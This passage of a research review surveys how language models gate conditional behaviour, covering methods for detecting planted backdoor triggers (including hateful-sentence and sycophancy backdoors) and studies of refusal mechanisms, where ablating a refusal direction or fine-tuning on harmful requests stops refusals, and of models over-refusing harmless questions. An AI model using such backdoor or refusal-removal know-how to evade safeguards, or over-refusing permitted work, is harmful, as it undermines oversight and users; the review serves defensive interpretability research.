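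A similar test for the checklist model compares a nurse prompt in which the user asks for a single paragraph with a tax-adviser prompt in which the user asks for a numbered list. A feature for the condition should be stronger on the nurse prompt, and a feature for the response should be stronger on the tax prompt. Measuring the candidate feature in the original model also rules out that it represents the response, because that model had not been trained to answer nurses with checklists. The feature could still represent the trigger's words, which can be tested with prompts like the nurse shark and the Finnish pharmacist.

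### Choosing candidates to test

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by steering only with the latents whose activity had risen most during fine-tuning. This method can miss a gate whose activity didn't rise. For example, if fine-tuning teaches a model to write checklists when the topic is medicine, the medicine latent may be as active as before, and only its effect will have changed.

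Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate effects instead. Let a be the activation at a prompt token, ā the average activation over many prompts, d a latent's direction, and g the gradient of the loss on a particular answer with respect to a. Replacing the latent's value with its average would raise that loss by approximately

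δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

A latent's attribution is the product of two factors. The first, the gradient, measures how strongly the latent could promote the answer, and the second measures how active it is on this prompt compared with its average. Suppose that on a nurse prompt the "medicine" latent is 2 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss on a checklist by 0.3, so its attribution is 0.6. The "numbered list" latent might lower the loss by 0.9 per unit but be only 0.1 above its average, for an attribution of 0.09. Ranking by gradient alone would put "numbered list" first, although "medicine" contributed more on this prompt.

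Researchers tested attribution on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. For 35 prompts, they compared a misaligned answer with an acceptable one and ranked latents by the difference in attribution. The top 100 included more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment through steering than the 100 whose activity had changed most, and their average effect was larger.

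The comparison is harder to set up for a well-trained conditional behaviour, because the method works best on answers the model itself has produced, and a model that reliably gives nurses checklists will hardly ever answer one in prose. The formula is also a linear approximation, which can be poor when a gate is saturated. If a nurse prompt is far above the threshold, a small change in the "medicine" feature has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero.

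### Reading the adapter

With LoRA, one can also look directly at what the fine-tune reads. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* records one number per token for each of the 448 read directions in its rank-1 adapter. After training on 1,000 worked reasoning examples, this adapter achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks, so it had learned most of the relevant behaviour.

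A language model then labelled each read direction using the 64 passages that activated it most. One direction responded to "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics. But the labelling model judged only 22% of the directions to have one clear meaning, about the same as for the model's ordinary neurons. When an SAE was trained on all 448 numbers together, 62% of its features were judged clear. Much of the interpretable information therefore lay in combinations of read directions rather than in single ones.

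These labels are evidence only of separation. Steering with the directions was inconclusive because it took more than 50 times their normal strength to have a noticeable effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack. Reasoning also includes many behaviours with many conditions. A rank-1 adapter for one planted trigger has less to fit into each direction, which may be why De Schamphelaere and colleagues could often recover the trigger word from it.

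At higher ranks the individual read directions stop being well defined. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = BM⁻¹MA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

The adapter with matrices BM⁻¹ and MA therefore behaves identically to the original one, but its rows are different. Suppose a rank-2 adapter reads "nurse" and writes "checklist", and separately reads "formal" and writes "polite". Its weight change is checklist·nurseᵀ + polite·formalᵀ. The same matrix equals

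checklist·(nurse + formal)ᵀ + (polite − checklist)·formalᵀ.

In the second version, the first row reads a mixture of "nurse" and "formal", and the second row appears to suppress checklists in formal text. The two versions are the same function, so no experiment on the model's behaviour could show which is right. The space that the rows span is the same in every equivalent version, and so is the read direction for any payload direction chosen in advance.

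*Watch the Weights* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by taking the singular vectors of the weight change, which are unique up to sign when the singular values differ. It uses the output-side vectors for monitoring and steering, and the same calculation also gives input-side vectors. But singular vectors are always at right angles to one another. If the adapter responds to "nurse" and "medicine", which overlap, at least one singular vector must match neither concept.

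Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) change the adapter itself in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They compute Ax, set negative entries to zero, and pass only the k largest to B. Mixing the rows of A then changes which entries are kept, and so changes the adapter's output. With matching changes to B, the rows can only be reordered or all rescaled by the same factor if the output is to stay the same. Each kept entry, which they call a latent, has its own read direction and write direction, so it works like a steering vector that is applied only under certain conditions.

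Researchers planted a backdoor in three models of up to 7 billion parameters. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag. 500 of these instructions also appeared a second time, with a trigger tag and a repeated hateful sentence as the answer. The researchers then looked for a set of latents that met two conditions. Switching off the set had to stop the behaviour on every test prompt, and switching off all the other latents had to leave the behaviour almost as frequent as before.

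In Gemma-2-2B, with adapters in nine layers, the set typically contained 7.4% of the TopKLoRA adapter's latents, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA of the same rank. Switching off a random set of the same size had no effect on the backdoor in the typical TopKLoRA model but removed it completely in the typical LoRA model. Removal tests can therefore mislead when the set is large, because ablating most of an adapter will stop nearly anything it does. Removing the TopKLoRA set also preserved 98% of the instruction-following gained in training, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA.

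Several sets of latents could implement the same backdoor. In one experiment, Masiak and colleagues let the backdoor examples update only certain latents. Switching those off always removed the behaviour, but keeping only those reproduced it in just two of eleven models. Smaller sets chosen from among them reproduced it in all eleven, apparently because some of the latents left out suppressed the behaviour.

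TopKLoRA makes it possible to investigate what each latent responds to, but Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual latents. A set of latents that implements the whole behaviour includes parts of the payload as well as the gate. Their search also compares each triggered prompt with a matching clean one, so it requires already knowing the trigger.

### When the condition is unknown

An auditor may know what a model does wrong but not when it does it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to work backwards from the behaviour to a trigger that was a concept rather than a fixed string. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply to prompts about fruit, prompts that combined fruit with snow sports, or prompts that combined astrology with prophetic language.

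One simple method is to take harmless prompts, compute the gradient that would make the fine-tuned reply more likely, and look for SAE latents whose directions are close to that gradient. The gradient is more useful here than attribution because the trigger's feature is inactive when the prompt lacks the trigger, so its attribution is near zero. A second method trains a sparse combination of latents to produce the reply when added to the model's activations.

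Both methods worked on these models. For the fruit model, the top two latents concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer" from the reply. For the combined trigger, the gradient method first found snow, then found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. One researcher built the astrology model, and another had to identify its trigger knowing only the reply. The second method gave him a short list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, and he found the right combination by writing prompts to test the possibilities.

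The methods failed on less artificial cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers searched for a peanut latent behind its warnings about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warning, but no recognisable peanut latent. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a Mars feature. The learned vectors produced the answer but did not resemble one. Many directions can push a model towards a given answer, and the one the model normally uses may not be the easiest for an optimiser to find.

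The toy models were also easier to analyse, partly because their replies were fixed and mostly mentioned the trigger's subject. Training had changed only the second half of the network, so an SAE for an earlier layer of the original model still fitted, whereas the banana model had changed throughout.

Other methods also work without prior knowledge of the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get a model to reproduce poisoned training examples that it has memorised, then look for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that a trigger causes. This can recover the words of a trigger, but it depends on memorisation and does not identify the feature that responds to them.

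Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for the inputs on which a suspect model does something unusual. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, but its training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much the last-token activations differ across all layers. Large differences mark prompts on which the suspect does something the copy was not trained to reproduce.

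Four of their test models had conditional behaviours that they trained into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 5% of the training data showed the behaviour and another 5% or so were near-miss negatives:

- One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books.
- One favoured redistribution when the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy.
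- One turned romantic towards users in acute emotional distress.
- One answered openly racist prompts with sexist remarks.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on ordinary subjects, and expressed each group's score in standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts. For the Voldemort model, the real trigger scored 204. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored about 6, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored almost 3. Each of these two groups matches only part of the trigger's condition, but together they suggest what it is. For the federal-job model, separate groups matching each half of the condition also scored above average. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts claiming to come from a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0.

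The method cannot establish that these scores measure the gate, with partial matches producing a partial signal that stays below the threshold. Training included near-misses, so the suspect may process Harry Potter prompts differently because it learned not to switch the behaviour on for them. At the last token of the prompt, some of the difference on triggered prompts may also come from the response the model is about to give. Scores for new near-misses also varied between models, from 3.7 for both the Voldemort model and the federal-job model to 0.9 for the romantic model and 0.5 for the racism-triggered one.

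Activation matching narrows down which prompts meet the condition, but it doesn't locate the condition inside the model. A person has to interpret the ranking it produces, and some of the prompt groups were deliberately chosen to be close to a trigger. The method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that an auditor might include by chance. When the trigger does have related topics, the ranking gives good candidates for the five tests. For the Voldemort model, the top groups make "Harry Potter" and "obsession" worth testing, separately and together.

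### A trace in the weights

A more direct approach is to look for the trigger in the weight change, without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers.

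Because a weight matrix stores the training inputs that needed large corrections, the weight change ΔW should respond strongly to activations on the trigger. Khilar runs the original model on every token in the vocabulary, records the average input x that each token k produces at an early layer l, and computes the size of ΔW x:

σₗ(k) = ‖ΔWₗ xₗ(k)‖, averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input.

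This score is not much use on its own, because every fine-tune of a given model amplifies many of the same directions. Scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes each token's score, subtracts the token's average score across comparisons of harmless fine-tunes, and divides by the standard deviation across those same comparisons. Khilar's answer is the token with the highest result at any scanned layer.

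After fixing the procedure, Khilar ran it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

That is an impressive reading of the trigger, but "ledger" alone cannot be the condition, since "Basalt ledger:" gets correct answers. The removal experiments are more informative. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so the changes that made the trigger readable were not necessary for the behaviour. Resetting progressively more layers suggested that the mechanism was spread redundantly over roughly the first eight, and that no block of four was essential. In another model, further training on harmless data had destroyed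 the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first.

A trace can appear before the behaviour works properly and remain after it has gone. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts near the Voldemort trigger stood out within a few dozen training steps, when the behaviour was still unreliable and often appeared on the wrong prompts.

One of Khilar's interventions did stop most of the behaviour. In 17 models from the development stage, removing the top-ranked token's direction from the weights of the first six layers reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 14%, while removing a random token's direction reduced it to 65%. But this doesn't identify the gate, because deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well. In a comparison on six models, deletion left a 5% success rate and the edit left 10%. Both interventions block part of the trigger, so they confirm that the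 backdoor needs the word but don't show which later signal makes the model respond to it by agreeing with the user.

The ranking also suits triggers made of particular words, in models of at most half a billion parameters. For the checklist model it might return "nurse", which would correctly describe the training data but fit all three possible gates. One would still need to try a prompt involving a pharmacist to tell whether the gate is "nurse" or "medicine".

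## Which features gate the refusals of ordinary chat models?

Refusal is a conditional behaviour that developers deliberately train into nearly every chat model. They usually want the model to refuse to help with anything harmful and to decline factual questions it cannot answer. Harmfulness and ignorance are harder to detect than a phrase like "You are a nurse", so a model may well rely on something that merely accompanies them.

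### Declining to answer about unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the features that gate factual refusals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The fine-tuning data for the chat model included examples that encourage it to refuse instead of making up an answer. But the study's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on the base model, the version before chat fine-tuning, so their latents represent things the model learned in pretraining.

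The researchers collected about 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested the model on facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Then they recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown names is

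s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active).

For example, a latent active on 70% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.65 for players. Each latent's overall score was its lowest across the four types of name, which rules out latents that only work for players or only for songs. The researchers also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. They called the highest-scoring remaining latent the "unknown entity" latent, and chose a "known entity" latent the same way, with known and unknown swapped.

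They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. It refused some of them without any intervention. When they added the unknown-entity direction, it refused almost 100% of the questions for all four types of name, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Refusals fell sharply when they removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that could write it.

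So a feature from before chat training passes the tests of existence, separation, removal and addition. The removal result is more convincing than the addition result, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves. Only the additions had a baseline, which was steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known-entity direction did not lower them.

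The latent may cause refusals partly by blocking recall. Certain attention heads retrieve facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to it less when the name is unknown. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for famous names. In Gemma 2 2B the reduction was significantly larger than for random latents in nine of ten comparisons, but in Gemma 2 9B it was larger in only one of ten.

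The developers wanted the model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer, but this gate responds to unfamiliar names. A misspelt name can be unfamiliar even when the model knows the answer. The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity latent is active on the correct versions. If the unknown-entity latent gates refusal, the chat model should be more likely to refuse a question about Michael Joordan's birthplace, even though it can answer the same question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues recorded the latents on these names but not whether the chat model refused, so this prediction is untested.

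The opposite error should occur when the name is famous and the fact is obscure. Circuit tracing in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found a likely case. When asked to name a paper by a particular author, the model invented one, apparently because the author's name was familiar.

The unknown-entity latent also detects new names imperfectly. It was active on 53% of 283 song titles from after the models' training data ended in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. Some of these titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

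Another possibility is that the latents only track how surprising a token is, since unfamiliar names tend to consist of tokens that are hard to predict. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between the latents' activity and the predictability of each token. These low correlations don't rule this out, because the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only about one token in 200. A signal that rare would have a low correlation with predictability even if it were active only on surprising tokens.

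### Other models, other gates

A small follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found 106 features in the base model that were active on Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but not on invented names. Ablating them weakened the model's predictions by 1.8%, while ablating 535 random features weakened them by 7.0%. The random set was five times larger, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that a small shared set of features controls recall of facts. The experiment did not test refusal, and the base model had no tendency to refuse these prompts.

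Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a different gate in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model 296 questions about facts from before its knowledge cutoff and 488 about later facts. Of the earlier questions, 153 were about obscure facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for best actor. The model got two thirds of these wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about facts after the cutoff, nearly all of which name a year.

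This suggests that Qwen's gate responds to recent dates more than to missing knowledge. A recent date is not enough to trigger a refusal, though, because the model also gave 246 wrong answers and 95 right ones to questions about facts after the cutoff. Among the questions it failed to answer correctly, its activations predicted refusals 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the questions' wording did. Kazei also wrote most of these questions to elicit refusals. A more direct test would be to change only the year in a question and check whether the model starts to refuse.

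According to Kazei, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to refuse by default unless features for familiar names suppress the refusal, whereas in Qwen something about the question has to switch refusal on. Circuit tracing in Claude showed that features for the assistant role directly activate "can't answer" features.

Kazei suggests that fine-tuning determines which behaviour is the default. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Qwen, whose developers describe no comparable training, refused 37% of the ones it failed to answer correctly. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways.

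Steering in Qwen also shows that a payload can be mistaken for a gate. One latent, from an SAE trained on the base model, was active on every refusal. Adding its direction made the model begin all 30 test answers with a refusal phrase, usually starting with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about a third of those answers were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate. The latent therefore seems to control the first word of the answer, and we can't learn from this steering how the model detects questions it should refuse.

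### Harmful requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, has a single direction that mediates refusal. Ablating it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this finding by describing several directions that produce different styles of refusal.

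Such a direction could represent harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by position, with harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and the decision at the last formatting token. They scored each activation h by whether it was closer to μ₁, the average for harmful requests that the model had refused, or to μ₂, the average for harmless requests that it had accepted:

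s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂).

This serves as a harmfulness score at the last token of the instruction. The score was mostly positive for harmful requests, even those the model accepted.

When Zhao and colleagues deleted the formatting tokens from the prompt, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B. This suggests that the models form part of the decision to refuse after processing the instruction.

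In the steering experiment, only the harmfulness direction changed the models' judgement of whether a request could cause harm, so it is the better candidate for the gate. Adding it to ordinary harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, but it had much less effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The decision to refuse probably depends on other inputs too.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction barely changed. Part of the signal at the last formatting token also survived. The researchers took the difference in activations at that token between harmful requests the models now accepted and ordinary harmless ones. Adding this difference to harmless requests still caused refusals. The training seems to have weakened the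 link from harmfulness to refusal without removing the models' ability to detect harmfulness.

The harmfulness direction also varies by category of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then asked Qwen2 whether requests involving hate, harassment or violence could cause harm, and tried to change its answer to "No" by subtracting a harmfulness direction. Subtracting the direction for the same category worked on 100% of requests, compared with 52% for the average direction across categories and 32% for the political campaigning direction.

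The two kinds of refusal may also interact. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that overlapping components carry information about both hallucination and refusal, and that training for factual accuracy often weakens refusals of harmful requests. These findings do not establish that the two kinds share a gate, and Kazei did not test whether Qwen's directions for factual and safety refusals are the same.

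### Harmless requests that models refuse

Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance. An obvious explanation is that the model's concept of harmfulness is so broad that it covers anything that mentions strangling. If so, the question should score as harmful at the end of the instruction.

Most of the harmless requests that Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 refused did not score as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a classifier, it labelled as harmless 100% of these requests for Llama 2, 92% for Qwen2 and 79% for Llama 3. An overly broad concept of harm could therefore explain about a fifth of these mistaken refusals in Llama 3 and fewer in the other two models. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because its examples of harmless requests seem to have included accepted requests from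 the same test collection, which have a similar style.

The harmfulness score explains the opposite error better. It labelled as harmless 41% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 accepted and 45% of those that Qwen2 accepted, but only 6% of those that Llama 2 accepted. In those cases the gate may have failed to detect the harm.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varies the harmfulness of requests and their wording independently. The model refused every harmful request even with alarming words removed, and these requests had an average harm score of 0.98. Harmless requests with alarming words scored only 0.23, yet the model refused 59% of them, compared with 8% of harmless requests in neutral language. Either harm or alarming wording can therefore cause refusal on its own, though wording does so less reliably.

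The study also shows that a low cosine similarity between two directions can be misleading. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers found a similarity of about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and a direction for refusal, and took this as evidence that refusal depends on something separate from harm. They withdrew that interpretation because wrongly refused requests in the data had made the two directions look more different than they were. Zhao and colleagues also report a similarity of about 0.1, in Llama 2, but their case for two signals rests more on the steering experiment.

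Something other than the harmfulness signal must therefore contribute to these refusals, either through a parallel route or at the step that determines whether the model refuses. Under the linear account of training, this could happen if words like "strangle" appear mostly in training requests that the model should refuse. The read direction will then include those words alongside harm, unless the data also has enough harmless requests that contain them.

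Harmless wording can have the same effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the parts of harmful training requests that express harmful intent. For example, removing "a bomb" from "Give me step-by-step instructions for building a bomb" leaves a phrase that could begin many ordinary requests. In the models' activations, the harmless queries they refused were closer to these leftover phrases than the harmless queries they accepted were. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the gate includes whatever tends to accompany harm in the training data.

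The wording of the refusals in the training data may also matter. These refusals usually begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then give a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on both parts or on the reasons alone. The model trained on both refused harmful requests, but also harmless ones that looked harmful. When trained on the reasons alone, it still refused harmful requests but answered the harmless ones. The stock phrases made the model rely more on superficial cues.

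One possible explanation is that a stock refusal phrase is the same whatever the harm. Every harmful training example then pushes the output in the same direction, and the features common to all those examples, including superficial ones, add up in the read direction. A refusal that gives a reason has to mention the particular harm, so the pushes vary with the request.

Findings differ on what happens later in the chain. In Zhao and colleagues' models, wrongly refused requests resembled other refused requests by the last formatting token. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that wrongly refused requests overlapped with accepted ones along the general refusal direction. Ablating that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so those refusals depend largely on it. Some wrongful refusals may arise through another mechanism, but the two studies used different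 models and prompts, which could also explain the difference.

### Do these features predate chat training?

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on harmful requests in a chat-like format. The models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. So even before chat training, the models could refuse harmful requests and had some ability to tell them apart from harmless ones.

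Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, may have learned refusal from ChatGPT conversations in their pretraining data. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, had almost no such data, because its web text predates ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. In a later check, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13%.

Adding the chat models' refusal direction to the base models raised their refusals of harmful requests to over 88% and also made them refuse harmless requests. Since the direction works both before and after fine-tuning, it looks more like a payload than a gate. Ablating the direction also nearly eliminated refusals in base Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. The ablation did not work in base LLaMA.

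The reverse transfer mostly fails. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, took refusal directions from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta's final chat version (Instruct), and from a separate fine-tune of the same base model on example conversations (Tulu). They used each direction to steer the Instruct model:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
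|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu | 36% | 98% |
| Base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. But a direction for whether a statement is true worked almost equally well when they moved it from the base model to the fine-tuned models.

But the base model's refusal direction worked poorly even in the base model, where ablating it only reduced refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%. It may therefore have failed in the chat model because the method did not find the right direction, rather than because fine-tuning built a new one. The Tulu direction also worked well in the Instruct model. These two separate fine-tunes of the same base model may have similar directions because both built on something already in the base model, though similar training data could have the same result.

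These experiments concern refusal directions, which mix detecting harm with responding to it. None of them measured Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction in a base model. The most direct evidence on its origin comes from circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "harmful request" features that are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant, the format of its fine-tuning data. These features receive input from many others that represent particular kinds of harmful content and are active mainly in text like the pretraining data. Fine-tuning apparently combined these existing concepts into a new concept of a harmful request.

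Fine-tuning may therefore create a new gate for harmful requests by combining features the base model already has. This would fit the differences that Zhao and colleagues found between categories of harm. It would also limit what researchers can predict from the base model. They could measure how strongly a new request activates each feature before fine-tuning, but they would need the fine-tuned model, or a good account of its training data, to know how much each feature contributes to the gate.

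## Do planted triggers attach to existing features?

Planted triggers are easier to study than ordinary refusals because researchers know the trigger and can compare prompts that contain it with prompts that almost do. With ordinary refusals, researchers rarely know exactly which inputs the developers wanted the model to refuse.

The most detailed studies of this kind use Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data. After the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", an English text continues in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" it continues in German. Because the triggers were planted during pretraining, we can learn only a limited amount about fine-tuning from these models. No earlier version of Gaperon has learned French but not the trigger, so we cannot check which features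 came first. We can only test whether the trigger uses the same parts of the model as ordinary French does.

### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which independently collect information from earlier tokens. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked separately for the heads that matter for the trigger and those that matter for the output language.

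To find the trigger heads, they added either the real trigger or an imitation Latin phrase of the same length to English passages. They ran the model on the passages with the imitation, replaced one head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French continuation became. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and patched a head's average output on French text into runs on English text.

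They then compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the triggers did not create them. The most important shared head also produced similar outputs for triggered and ordinary French, except in the smallest model.

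Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers co-opt existing language components. Their evidence is convincing for the payload. But their method ranks heads by their effect on the French output, so it favours heads that help to produce French for whatever reason. A head that recognises the Latin phrase could easily be missing from the list if many other heads also recognise it. Comparing the lists with random ones is also a lenient test, since some heads probably influence the next word in almost any task. A comparison with the top heads for an unrelated behaviour would be stricter.

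Ablation supports the conclusion for German but not clearly for French. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have several ways to produce it.

They also patched whole layers to find where the model first distinguishes the real trigger from the imitations. It does so within the first 7.5–25% of its layers, but most of the important trigger heads in the 8B model are in the last third, so something must carry the signal from the early layers to those heads.

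### What happens between detection and output

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, restored one component at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for French came back.

Many heads in layers 3–7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token. No single head restored more than about 3% of the preference. None of these heads had any effect when the researchers shuffled the tokens, but the trigger's three words work in almost any order as long as each word stays intact. The heads therefore seem to detect the individual words and add up the results.

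The researchers next trained a probe (a simple classifier) at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. Disrupting the last token's activation at any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was present at every layer. In the final layer, the MLP, which processes each token separately, restored 62% of the preference for French.

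Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels at right angles to the model's natural French direction, but their evidence is limited. They calculated a French direction from each of 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16–29 these directions varied so much that their average means little. As they acknowledge, this leaves no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. Probes trained on 30 pairs might also fail to detect French in an unusual context, such as straight after a Latin phrase. A model predicts the next word from the last token, so it is unsurprising that disrupting that token matters. The experiments do show that the signal in the middle layers doesn't resemble ordinary French, but it could still use other existing features.

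Both studies find that attention in layer 17 matters, but they differ on later layers. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads in layers 27 and 30 highly, while Kulumba and colleagues report no comparable effect there. This may be because the studies disrupted the trigger in different ways and used different measures.

### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues used SAEs to break the signal into individual latents. They scored each latent on how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary translation requests and pretraining documents. The translation requests help rule out latents that only represent "French comes next". The score, F1, equals 1 if a latent is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then ablated the best-scoring latents and steered with them to test which ones controlled the language.

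In layer 15 of the 8B model, they found latents with an F1 of 1.0 in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, and the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The attention and MLP latents had hardly any control over the French switch. Steering with them produced French at most 2% of the time, and ablating them reduced triggered French by at most 2 percentage points. With the best SAE for the residual stream, steering with one latent turned 89% of untriggered continuations French. Ablating a small set of latents reduced triggered French from 82% to 3%.

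This fits the circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced. By layer 15, the residual stream has carried the signal for several layers, and a component there can read it and write a trace that the switch doesn't depend on. So a latent that tracks the trigger perfectly may be a side effect of detection.

In that same SAE, one latent was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. Since it is active for both, its activity alone cannot determine which language the model should use. It seems to represent something like "one of the planted phrases is present", a concept the model is unlikely to have formed without those phrases. The 8B model had latents that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, and the 1B model had none.

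There are two reasons for caution. About 1% of the text used to train this SAE contained triggers, far more than in pretraining, which made the SAE more likely to learn latents for them. The comparison prompts also included no imitation Latin, so the shared latent may respond to a wider range of odd phrases.

At layer 15, SAEs trained on text without triggers contained latents that could steer the model into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But replacing the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions nearly abolished the triggered switch, leaving it at 16% for French and 0% for German. We would expect this if the features of ordinary text do not carry the trigger's signal at that layer, but the evidence is weak because some SAEs trained with triggers also lost the signal.

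By layer 26, the signal survived reconstruction by SAEs whose training data contained no triggers. Ablating these SAEs' latents reduced the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and of triggered German from 92% to 39%. Some of the signal had apparently moved onto features that are also active on ordinary text.

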